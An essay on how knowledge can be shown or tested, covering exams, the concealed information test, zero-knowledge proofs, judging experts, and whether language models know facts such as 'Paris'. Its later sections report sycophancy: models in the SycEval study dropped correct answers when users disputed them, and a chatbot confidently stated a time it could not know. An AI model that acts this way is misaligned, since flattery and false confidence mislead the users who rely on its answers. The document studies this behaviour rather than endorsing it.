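Copying is a different problem, because asking more questions doesn't help to rule it out. A pupil who can see a good neighbour's paper will do as well on a hundred questions as on ten, so right answers are about as likely from copying as from knowing (a likelihood ratio of about 1). To rule out copying, the examiner has to change the conditions, for example by giving neighbours different papers or asking each pupil new questions aloud. Even then, somebody who has just looked up the answers in an atlas will pass, so the examiner can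 conclude that this person knows the answers now, but not that they knew them yesterday.

### A subject and a single fact

A test is usually better evidence that a person knows a subject than that they know any particular fact in it. Suppose Beth scores eight out of ten. On a simple model, she knows *k* of the answers and guesses a quarter of the others correctly, so her expected score is *k* + (10 − *k*) / 4. Setting this equal to eight gives *k* of about 7.3. About seven of her eight right answers came from knowledge and one was probably luck, but the score doesn't show which one. If "Canberra" is one of the eight, the probability that she knew it is about 92%.

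That is still higher than the 80% from a single correct answer, because her other answers suggest that she knows most capitals. But they are only indirect evidence about Canberra, since Beth could know every other capital in the world and have picked Canberra at random.

An examiner can add more questions about capitals, but repeating the one about Australia provides little more evidence. If Beth guessed "Canberra" the first time, she will probably say it again. It helps more to ask in another way, such as which city a visitor to the Australian parliament should fly to. But this also tests other knowledge, such as that parliaments usually meet in capitals.

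Reliabilists have a further reason to prefer many answers, because a long run of them directly tests how reliable a person's memory is. One right answer could come from a good memory or a lucky guess.

### Checking an answer without knowing it already

An examiner normally has a list of correct answers, but people can also show their knowledge to someone who doesn't already have it, if that person can find out the truth later. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people can't tell now whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can reasonably conclude that she has some way of knowing these things.

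Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A driver who can't repair a car can still see whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. In *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, Tompa describes someone who claims to know the prime factors of a 500-digit number, which are the primes that multiply together to give it. The listener may have no method that can find these factors, but can confirm them with a few simple tests.

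These questions are also hard to answer correctly by guessing. Goldman points out that a doctor has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, so she is unlikely to guess the right one. But one success is weaker evidence of her knowledge than this suggests, because some patients would have recovered anyway and several medicines may work. A checker therefore has to compare the doctor's patients with untreated ones.

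So the checker needs some access to the truth, but doesn't need to know the answer in advance or be able to find it alone. This also weakens the sceptic's point about reasons. The driver can judge the mechanic by the repaired car without asking for the mechanic's reasons, or the reasons for those reasons. A sceptic can still ask how the driver knows that the car has started, but can ask the same kind of question of anyone about anything, so it creates no special difficulty about showing knowledge to other people.

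### Looking for knowledge that someone denies

Tests like these need cooperation, which a burglar who claims to know nothing about a burglary won't give. The concealed information test, which researchers also call the guilty knowledge test, looks for signs that a person recognises something, whatever they say about it. (Researchers try something similar with language models when they look for facts in the hidden states instead of the output.)

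Suppose a thief has stolen a bracelet from a shop, and the police have kept secret what was taken. An examiner asks the suspect what the thief took, and presents a necklace, a watch, a bracelet, a ring and a brooch in turn. Sensors record how well the suspect's skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweating. They often record breathing and heart rate too. If the suspect recognises the bracelet, it should produce a larger skin response than the other items, along with shallower breathing and a slower heartbeat. An innocent person doesn't know which item was stolen and should, on average, respond to the bracelet no differently from the rest.

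*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes the most common lie-detector test, in which the examiner compares responses to a question about the crime ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") with responses to a question about dishonesty in general. An innocent suspect can easily tell which question is the accusation and may react to it out of fear. In the concealed information test, an innocent suspect has no reason to fear the bracelet more than the watch.

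The examiner can therefore calculate the risk of a false accusation in advance, as with the four-option test. If an innocent person is equally likely to respond most strongly to any of five items, the critical item has a 20% chance of drawing the strongest response. With six such questions, the chance of this happening on at least four is about 1.7%. The examiner can lower the risk by asking more questions or requiring more hits. *What's on your mind?* (2014) presents this as the test's main advantage over ordinary lie detection, which people can use in more situations but produces more false accusations.

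The psychologist David Lykken published the first influential studies. In one, some people committed mock crimes and others did not. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, skin responses identified 88% of the "guilty" people and wrongly implicated none of the innocent. In the other, Lykken used 25 biographical details about 20 people and detected all 20 people.

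Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* combined 80 laboratory studies of skin responses. The average effect size was 1.55, meaning roughly that people who had the information scored 1.55 standard deviations above people who didn't. Mock-crime studies had the highest average, 2.09. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, these effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.93. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites another meta-analysis with the same average for skin responses and smaller effects for breathing (1.11) and heart rate (0.89).

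*Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* summarises the results of Ben-Shakhar and Elaad as a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. At those rates, a positive result is about 21 times as likely for a suspect who has the information as for one who doesn't. It would raise the probability that a suspect has the information from 50% to 95%, but from 10% to only 70%. A negative result would lower a probability of 50% to 15%, which is still far too high to clear the suspect.

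Outside the laboratory, the hardest condition to meet is that only the culprit and the examiners know the critical details. If a newspaper has mentioned the bracelet, an innocent reader may respond to it as strongly as the thief. The thief must also have noticed and remembered what the examiner asks about, and a real burglar in a hurry may remember less than a student following instructions in a mock crime. Suspects can try to hide recognition by producing responses to the other items, for example by biting their tongue.

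Even an accurate result shows only that the suspect recognised something. A witness might recognise the bracelet, and so might someone who heard about the theft from the thief. A person who owns a similar bracelet might respond to it without knowing anything about the crime. A response to one question is therefore weak evidence that the suspect knows *that* the thief took a bracelet. If the suspect responds to the right item for many unrelated details, the pattern is much harder to explain without knowledge of the crime.

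A recent version of the concealed information test may allow examiners to look for information they don't have. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, told some of their 81 participants the location of a supposed terrorist attack, then showed everyone a dot moving across a map. As the dot passed the target, breathing became shallower and skin conductance rose, but only in the informed participants. The researchers already knew where the target was, whereas police who didn't would have to find it from the responses alone, which is harder because people also respond to places for other reasons.

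### Proving that one knows a secret

People sometimes want to prove that they know something without revealing it. Someone who proves their identity with a password has to reveal the password, and a dishonest recipient can then use it to impersonate them. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else that the checker couldn't have worked out alone.

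In *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, Quisquater, Guillou and Berson illustrate the idea with a story about a cave. Its entrance forks into two passages that seem to be dead ends, but magic words open a wall between them. A man called Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without saying them in front of her. He goes down one passage while she waits outside. She then walks to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out which passage he must return by. He can always obey if he knows the words, but otherwise he can obey only when she happens to name the passage he is already in, which is half the time.

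A cheat therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1 / 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This is also the chance of guessing all ten answers correctly on the four-option test. In the story they play 40 rounds, which reduces the chance to about one in a trillion.

Real systems use arithmetic instead of a cave. Tompa gives a method for proving that one knows a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by some number *N*. Suppose *N* is 35 and the prover's secret is 8. The square of 8 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 29, so 29 is public and the prover claims to know a square root of it. Each round goes as follows:

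1. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends its square, 9.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either the random number or the secret multiplied by the random number.
3. The prover sends 3 in the first case and 8 × 3 = 24 in the second.
4. The checker squares the reply. In the first case, 3² must equal 9. In the second, 24² must leave the same remainder as 29 × 9, and both leave 16.

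Anyone who could give both replies for the same 9 could divide one by the other and get the secret, since 24 / 3 = 8. A prover who doesn't know a root can prepare for only one of the two requests, so they get caught half the time. The checker sees only one reply per round, and that reply is a random number that reveals nothing about the secret. With a number as small as 35, anyone can find a root by trial and error, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one when *N* has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret.

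The proof convinces only the person who chose the requests. In the cave story, a rival reporter films an actor who doesn't know the magic words, and cuts every scene in which he comes out of the wrong passage. A court can't tell the edited film from the real one. The rival could also have agreed on the requests with the actor in advance. Likewise, a list of correct exam answers is good evidence for an examiner who knows that the candidate hadn't seen the questions, but much weaker evidence for a stranger who reads it later.

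### What "knowing" means in these proofs

To show that such a method works, cryptographers have to define what it means for a prover to know a secret. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) define a prover as knowing a secret if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, could question the prover and compute the secret from the replies.

In the example, the extractor runs the prover until it has sent 9 and asks for the random number, which is 3. It then returns the prover to the moment after it sent 9, asks for the other reply, which is 24, and divides 24 by 3. An ordinary checker can't do this, because the prover never answers both requests about the same number.

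The definition also has to cover provers who succeed only some of the time. In a single round, a prover can convince the checker half the time without knowing anything, and Bellare and Goldreich call this the knowledge error. If a prover succeeds with probability *p* and the knowledge error is *κ*, the extractor must find the secret in an average number of steps no greater than

(a polynomial in the length of the problem) / (*p* − *κ*).

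The extractor may take longer with a prover who barely does better than a cheat, but it must still succeed. Repeating the round 20 times reduces *κ*, the cheat's chance of success, from 1/2 to about one in a million. Earlier definitions, including the one by Feige and colleagues, required little or nothing when the prover rarely succeeds, and Bellare and Goldreich show that this made them inadequate for some later uses.

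Even here, the checker gets strong evidence rather than certainty. Feige and colleagues call the justification "purely statistical", because a cheat might guess every request correctly. The checker must also trust that the prover couldn't predict the coin.

The definition omits much of what philosophers have thought knowledge involves, including belief, confidence and awareness. Feige and colleagues note that a program may not be "aware" of a secret it knows. The secret might be in a part of its code that it can't reach, or might emerge only when someone combines the results of many runs. In this respect the definition fits Radford's view of the unconfident examinee, who remembers the date but thinks he is guessing. The definition also places no condition on how the prover got the secret, so a thief who copied it passes, as does someone who guessed it by luck.

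In other ways the definition is too broad. Anyone can quickly find the factors of 35, so an extractor could produce them without the prover's help, and every prover would count as knowing them. But people don't know everything they could easily work out. Someone who has never thought about 391 doesn't yet know that it is 17 × 23, even if they could find the factors in a few minutes with a pencil.

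The method also does not extend easily to facts like the capital of Australia. It requires a secret that is hard to find and a precise rule for checking it, such as squaring a number and comparing remainders. No calculation shows that Canberra is the capital, and Australia has few enough cities that someone could guess it. Ana can show that she knows the name only by giving it, or by doing something else that depends on it.

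### Picking out good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig asks what purpose the concept of knowledge serves, rather than what conditions knowledge must meet. People need true information and often can't get it for themselves, so they need to pick out others who will give them the right answer. Craig suggests that the concept of knowledge developed to meet this need, as a way to identify good informants.

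On this view, a person who would give the right answer is useful only if others can recognise that she is likely to be right. A traveller who wants to know which of two roads leads to a village therefore looks for what Craig calls indicator properties, features that go with telling the truth on the subject, such as living nearby. If Craig is right, the sceptic's argument can't be right about people in general, because the concept of knowledge would not have helped people find informants if nobody could ever have good reason to apply it to someone else.

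Beth and Carl show how the signs can mislead. Beth is a poor informant about Australia, because she would present the right answer as a guess and a listener might ignore it. Carl seems to be a good informant but isn't. Many people still think that Beth knows the capital, which suggests that someone can know something without being a good informant about it. The thief who denies recognising the bracelet knows about it but refuses to tell anyone, and Mick Ali knows the magic words but keeps them to himself.

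Craig's followers can reply that the concept of knowledge has become broader than it was at first. People want information at different times and for different purposes, so they came to use "know" for anyone with a suitable connection to the truth, even if a particular listener couldn't recognise that connection or get an answer from them. The thief can then count as knowing, but the theory becomes harder to test, because the concept's origin no longer determines who knows. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (2004) contrasts Craig's approach with traditional analysis, since Craig starts from the value of knowledge and only then asks how well the result fits people's judgements about cases.

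### Choosing between experts

It is especially hard to pick a good informant when two experts disagree and the listener knows too little to judge the subject. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of them, including their qualifications
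- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Novices usually can't assess experts' arguments directly, because they don't know whether the premises are true. Goldman suggests they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to. That may show that the first expert knows more, or that she is a practised debater.

An expert's interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Differences in which drugs the two groups chose to study might explain part of the gap, but a novice with no other evidence still has a reason to prefer the expert who gains nothing from the answer.

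Counting experts is riskier, because some may only be repeating others, as Carl's friend repeats what he told her about Sydney. Goldman extends the likelihood ratio to two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. Writing X and Y for their beliefs, the combined ratio is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Suppose the first fraction is 3. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% when X is wrong, the second fraction is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and the combined ratio is 3 × 2 = 6. Y's agreement can therefore add evidence even if she learned the view from X, as long as she would have been less likely to accept it if it were false. Goldman concludes that a smaller group of reliable experts who think for themselves can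 outweigh a larger group of followers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide whom to believe. But he argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. Her agreement is then some evidence about the leader's reliability, even if she accepts everything the leader says. In Goldman's terms, this would matter to a novice who isn't sure how reliable the leader is.

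Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence, since novices can check whether a prediction came true or a repair worked without becoming experts themselves. A few verified experts can also vouch for many others, because the people they train have probably learned the same methods. But a novice often can't get the records in time. Goldman's example is a juror in a civil trial who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other and has no chance to find out how often either has been right.

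## What a correct completion shows about a language model

If a language model receives the words "The capital of France is", it will very probably continue with "Paris". A teacher would normally take the same answer from a pupil as evidence that the pupil knows the fact. With a model, at least three processes could produce it:

- The training texts contain that exact sentence many times, and the model reproduces a memorised string.
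- "Paris" often occurs near "France" and "capital", and the model produces the city most strongly associated with those words.
- The model has stored the relation between France and its capital, and uses it in many contexts, including ones unlike any sentence in the training texts.

A model might combine these processes, and people do too. A child may learn to recite "Paris" before she knows what a capital is.

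The completion does little to distinguish a stored relation from word association, because Paris is both the capital of France and by far its most famous city. Suppose a model with the stored relation would answer "Paris" 99% of the time, and a model with only the association 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so the answer barely raises the odds that the model has stored the relation. Any test made up of famous capitals has the same problem. Australia makes a better test for models, as it does for pupils, because a model that relied on association would tend to answer "Sydney".

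### Changing the question

Researchers can learn more by varying the prompt. The table shows what each process would probably produce on its own.

| Test | Example | Memorised string | Word association | Stored relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "The French seat of government is the city of" | No reliable answer | Paris | Paris |
| Competing prompt | "Lyon, Lyon, Lyon. The capital of France is" | Paris | Perhaps Lyon | Paris |
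| Reversed question | "Paris is the capital of" | No reliable answer | France | France, if the relation works in both directions |
| Consequence | "The sea nearest to the French capital is the" | No reliable answer | Perhaps the Mediterranean | English Channel |
| False suggestion | "I'm sure it's Lyon, but what is the capital of France?" | Perhaps Paris | Perhaps Lyon | Paris, unless training favours agreement |

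No single row is enough to show that a model has stored the relation between a country and its capital. The model could have memorised several wordings, for example, and the question about the sea also requires some geography. If a model gets all five right for many countries, including ones whose capital is not their best-known city, its results are much harder to explain without a stored relation.

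Another check is to leave out a word the answer should depend on. If a model still completes "The capital of the country is" with "Paris", the word "France" may have contributed little to its original answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Biran and colleagues used a check like this to remove facts that a model could get right by guessing.

### Results from 2019 to 2025

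Early research used a much simpler test. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank (or "cloze") questions made from facts in databases such as Wikidata. They counted a model as knowing a fact if its most probable word was the right one. BERT-large, the best model they tried, was right on about 32% of the facts in their largest set. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, it was right about 75% of the time. BERT-large is tiny by current standards, so these scores are now of historical interest, but many later studies adopted the method.

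LAMA counts a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one wording of it. Fierro and colleagues object that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but give "Hamburg" for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues compared many such pairs of wordings and found that BERT-large gave the same answer to both only about 60% of the time. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed in 2020 that BERT could also go wrong when a prompt was negated or preceded by a distracting word. It completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and it completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". A model that responds this way is relying heavily on association, even when its answer to the ordinary question is true.

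The best-known failure involves reversed questions. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could name the right person from the description in 97% of new prompts, but could give the right description from the name in only about 0.1%. They also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (Tom Cruise's mother, for example, is Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

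The celebrity result has other possible explanations. Few texts begin with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and go on to her son, and developers may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people. The invented facts avoid both problems, because the researchers controlled the order of the training sentences. But failing a reversed question doesn't show that a model lacks the fact altogether, since people who know the alphabet also struggle to recite it backwards. A correct answer to the reversed question about Paris shows little, because ordinary texts state the fact in both orders thousands of times.

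The failure seems to come from the way training stores facts, since Berglund and colleagues found that models could answer in either direction when the prompt contained the fact. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They reduced the problem by having a model draw inferences from the training texts and adding those inferences to the training data.

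Other researchers have edited a fact inside a model and tested whether its related answers change to match. If an edit makes a model answer that the footballer Lionel Messi has joined a different club, the model should also change its answers about the league he plays in and the country where he lives. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that models edited with existing methods could give the new fact accurately but did very badly on questions that combined it with other facts. A model can therefore give an answer without drawing the consequences that should follow from it. Facts learned in ordinary training may be less isolated than edited ones, because thousands of related sentences help to establish them.

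*SycEval* (Aaron Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tested resistance to false suggestions by disputing the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and a wrong answer to a right one in about 44%. These questions were much harder than naming the capital of France, so the same models might never have given up "Paris". A model that drops a right answer may also still have the fact stored, just as a nervous pupil can know an answer and withdraw it when the teacher frowns.

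In most of these studies, the researchers chose which facts to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, let the model supply them. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for facts about a starting subject, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi, then for facts about every new name in its answer, and so on until no new names appeared. A complete run on ancient Babylon produced about 1,670 names and 11,700 statements. They ran the procedure ten times on each of three topics, with the model set to choose the most probable word at every step.

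The researchers measured the overlap between two runs as the number of names that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in at least one. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the companies in a German share index. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.33 means they share about half their names. Some of the differences were only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When the researchers also counted names with nearly the same meaning, they could match 58% of the names on Babylon and 69% of those on the share index.

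Runs agreed more about well-known subjects. For Babylon, the overlap rose from 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata to 0.51 for the quarter of names with the most Wikidata entries. Changing the starting subject or adding randomness made little difference, but changing the language or the model had a larger effect. The run in French was one of three that the researchers had to stop after 96 hours, because the model kept generating slightly different names for the same things.

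These figures measure how stable a model's output is across runs, not whether it is true. Two runs can differ because each lists different true facts, and a model can repeat the same error every time. But if the popularity pattern holds more widely, a correct answer about Paris is weak evidence of how firmly a model has stored a fact about a minor Babylonian official.

### Whether predicting words can be knowing a fact

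Suppose a model passes all these tests for Paris. It may still seem odd to say that it knows the fact, because it is a program for predicting words. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan develops this objection in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). In his main example, a man called Bob and a chatbot both answer "Burundi" when someone asks which country lies south of Rwanda. Applied to Paris, his argument runs roughly as follows:

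1. A bare model, meaning the weights and network without any surrounding system, only works out which words are likely to come next.
2. Words that state a fact are not special to the model in the way they are to people.
3. To know or believe something in the full sense, one must be able to tell truth from falsehood, which includes checking claims against the world and revising them.
4. A bare model can't do this.
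5. Therefore it does not know that Paris is the capital of France, even if it knows, in some sense, that the word "Paris" is likely to come next.

To support step 2, Shanahan compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire", and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". The answers concern the real world, a novel and a rhyme, but the model performs the same operation each time. He adds that knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*, because the second phrase makes no sense.

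The rhyme shows that a program can predict words without knowing a fact. But the rhyme contains no fact to know, so it doesn't show that prediction never involves knowing one.

Critics of the argument reply that accurate prediction may require a model to represent facts. The correct continuation of many texts depends on which city is the French capital, and most of those texts will not be in the training data. Memorised sentences can't cover them all, but a stored fact can help with many of them. Since training strengthens whatever improves prediction, it may lead the model to represent the fact. On this view, "it only predicts words" describes the model's task but not how the model performs it.

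Shanahan accepts that training can produce mechanisms nobody designed, and that a model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does. But he thinks a bare model doesn't literally know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, any more than Wikipedia does, because the model has nothing outside its texts to check its words against. He concludes that its mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether its words are true.

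That last claim is too strong if sensitivity means only that the answers depend on the facts. Broersen (2025) points out in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that a model's answers would have been different if the world had been different, because people would have written different texts. Someone who has never been to France also relies on other people's words for the answer "Paris". The remaining difference is that she can go and look, or notice a report that the capital has moved, and a bare model can do neither. The disagreement is therefore about step 3. A simple reliabilist would reject that step, because simple reliabilism doesn't require believers to be able to check their beliefs. But a reliabilist still has to explain what makes a fact stored in a model a belief.

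### Other kinds of knowledge

Some philosophers grant that models have a limited kind of knowledge. One argument for this view uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which is true belief produced by a reliable ability, and reflective knowledge, which also requires some understanding of why one's belief is reliable. If a model reliably answers questions about capitals, its answer "Paris" could count as animal knowledge even though the model, like BonJour's clairvoyant, has no access to reasons. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models come close to meeting the reliabilist standard because they reliably pass on information that people have already justified. But he thinks only a grasp of the reasons produces knowledge, so in his view the model transmits the fact about Paris without knowing it.

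Reliabilists also need to specify which process is reliable. The same completion is an instance of both "answering questions about the capitals of large countries", which is probably reliable, and "answering questions about anything", which is much less so. Reliabilists face this problem with people too, but it is worse with a program that names the capital of France in the same way as it names an invented Babylonian official.

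In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", the ordinary human kind, which draws on structured mental models of how the world works. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can connect that fact with a map, a government and a train journey. A language model may recover some of that structure if it helps with prediction, so the two kinds of knowledge can overlap to different degrees. The proposal doesn't specify how much structure a model needs to "know" something in the ordinary sense. The questions about consequences in the table are one way to estimate how much of this structure a model has.

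Broersen has practical reasons for saying that models know things. He doubts that they believe or justify anything, but he thinks people can make sense of a conversation with a chatbot only by treating its answers as what it knows. He compares this to saying that a book contains knowledge, even though only the author ever believed any of it. He then makes two further claims:

- The knowledge a chatbot states does not guide how it behaves in conversation.
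- More training can hide this disconnect but cannot remove it.

Broersen's main example is chess. Chatbots can state all the rules, including obscure ones, and play fairly well, but then suddenly make an illegal move. He infers that the moves come from patterns in recorded games, not from the rules the chatbot can state. To argue that training can't fix this, he imagines texts that give false rules but describe only legal games. A model trained on them would learn both patterns, so it would state the false rules and play by the true ones. He argues that this could not happen if the model's stated knowledge guided its play.

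The thought experiment shows that training *could* produce a model whose statements about chess are unconnected to its moves, but not that a model trained on consistent texts would be like this. Many people speak grammatical English while believing false grammar rules that their schoolteachers taught them, yet other rules they learned do affect how they write. An illegal move is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know the rules, since the absent-minded driver in Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's story heads for a bridge that most people say he knows is closed. Broersen describes reports of illegal moves but does not measure how often they happen. A chatbot's stated knowledge could also affect its behaviour, because its earlier words are part of the input for its next ones. If it writes "a bishop moves diagonally" just before choosing a move, that sentence can influence the choice.

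Broersen makes an exception for truth-telling, because in that case the behaviour is itself the statement of what the model knows. His argument therefore does not count against saying that a chatbot knows that Paris is the capital of France. It would apply if the chatbot said so but then booked a hotel in Lyon when asked to plan a trip to the capital.

### Five definitions applied to Paris

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions for a model. All but one of the five depend on belief, which they define without mentioning feelings. A model *believes* a proposition p if it assigns high confidence to p compared with the alternatives, such as "Paris" compared with "Lyon" and "Marseille". They also define a stricter kind of belief, which requires that

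1. the model believes p;
2. it believes everything that follows from p; and
3. it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

| Account of knowledge | What the model needs | The Paris case |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes it in the strict sense | The completion is evidence for condition 1 only |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training text that states p | Probably met if someone can find the text or check the reasoning |
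| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Met trivially if every output counts, otherwise unknown |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Unknown |
| Predictive accuracy | The model probably has true belief, in the strict sense, about p and about the relevant things that follow from it | Met if related answers are mostly right |

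Under the *true belief* account, a model knows that Paris is the French capital only if it is also confident that Lyon is not, that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital, and so on for every consequence. No finite test can cover them all, and no person would meet this standard, since people don't believe everything that follows from what they know. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a sample of consequences, which makes the account usable, but a model that passes could still fail on a consequence that wasn't tested.

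They illustrate this with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur, and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict standard the model didn't know that they are. That verdict seems harsh, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is a general remark that even a zoologist might make while allowing for exceptions. On the account based on *predictive accuracy*, which tolerates occasional errors, the model did know.

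The model also passed the test for *justified true belief*. When Fierro and colleagues asked for an explanation, it defined a mammal, listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals, and noted the exceptions, and the researchers judged the steps correct. To justify its answer about Paris, a chatbot could easily add that the French president and parliament are there. But the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study also gave sensible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. A good explanation shows that a justification exists, but researchers need other evidence to show that it influenced the answer. Tracing the answer to a reliable training text would help, though a text can contain a true sentence without having influenced the answer.

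The definition of knowledge *as basic* has a more serious fault, because it leaves out truth. If everything a model outputs is in its knowledge bank, then a model that outputs "Sydney" knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which nobody can know because it is false. One could instead look for a separate store of known facts inside the model, but Fierro and colleagues reported in 2024 that no one had found one. They take the definition of knowledge as basic from Timothy Williamson, who also holds that people can know only truths. They are also imprecise in crediting justified true belief to Robert Nozick, who is better known for replacing justification with a different condition.

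The account based on *intellectual virtue* is the hardest to apply. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and later for answers that people like, so it isn't clear what it could mean for a model to be motivated only by truthfulness. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* also relies on a model's internal structure to argue that models can have tacit knowledge.

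### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists. They read a made-up story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated how far they agreed with statements of the five accounts. Intellectual virtue was the most popular account among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of computer scientists also agreed with it. Justified true belief had the agreement of 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Both groups rejected knowledge as basic. On true belief, 49% of philosophers disagreed and 52% of computer scientists agreed. Most philosophers (60%) disagreed with predictive accuracy, while computer scientists were split.

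A fill-in-the-blank test therefore does not measure knowledge under the accounts that people liked best. LAMA and its successors come closest to measuring true belief or predictive accuracy, and most of them do not check a model's answers for consistency or test their consequences.

The two groups also disagreed about whether models know anything:

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
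|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave some other answer. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent either profession. The wording may also have affected the answers. The predictive accuracy statement used the word "useful", which Fierro and colleagues think may have put people off, and the true belief statement did not mention consistency. The difference between the answers for "now" and "in theory" is more informative, because the same people answered both questions. Some evidently thought current models lacked something that a future model could have.

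### Assistants and systems that look things up

Most people who ask a language model for the capital of France use an assistant, not a bare model. Shanahan thinks the extra training that produces an assistant changes little. A bare model estimates which words are likely to follow, and an assistant estimates which likely words its users and raters would approve of. He thinks a simple chatbot, unlike a bare model, is the kind of thing that *could* have beliefs, but that it has none because exchanging text with a user does not give it enough contact with the world.

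When a question is easy, raters usually approve the true answer, since almost all of them know that "Paris" is right. When they can't easily check an answer, they may approve a false one. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters prefer confident, complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so training teaches models to sound as if they know. In one example, a commercial chatbot stated that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, it apologised and agreed. This is a single conversation from 2024, but it shows why an assistant's confident tone adds little to the evidence its answer provides.

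Assistant training can still affect whether a model counts as knowing something under some of the definitions. It can make the model's answers more accurate and consistent, which matters for true belief and predictive accuracy. It also makes the model more likely to explain its answers when asked, but this doesn't show whether the explanation had anything to do with the answer.

Looking facts up makes a bigger difference. A chatbot with access to a clock can find out the time in Tokyo, and one that searches an encyclopedia can check the capital of France. Shanahan says that the word "belief" is then a little less misleading, because the whole system can seek evidence and change its answer to fit. He still thinks the system is very different from a person who shares a world with other speakers. Justified true belief also becomes easier to test, since a user can open the page the system cites.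 A reliabilist would judge the search and the choice of sources along with the model. If the system finds the right answer only by searching, it resembles someone who has just consulted an atlas, and its success doesn't show whether the model inside it had stored the fact.

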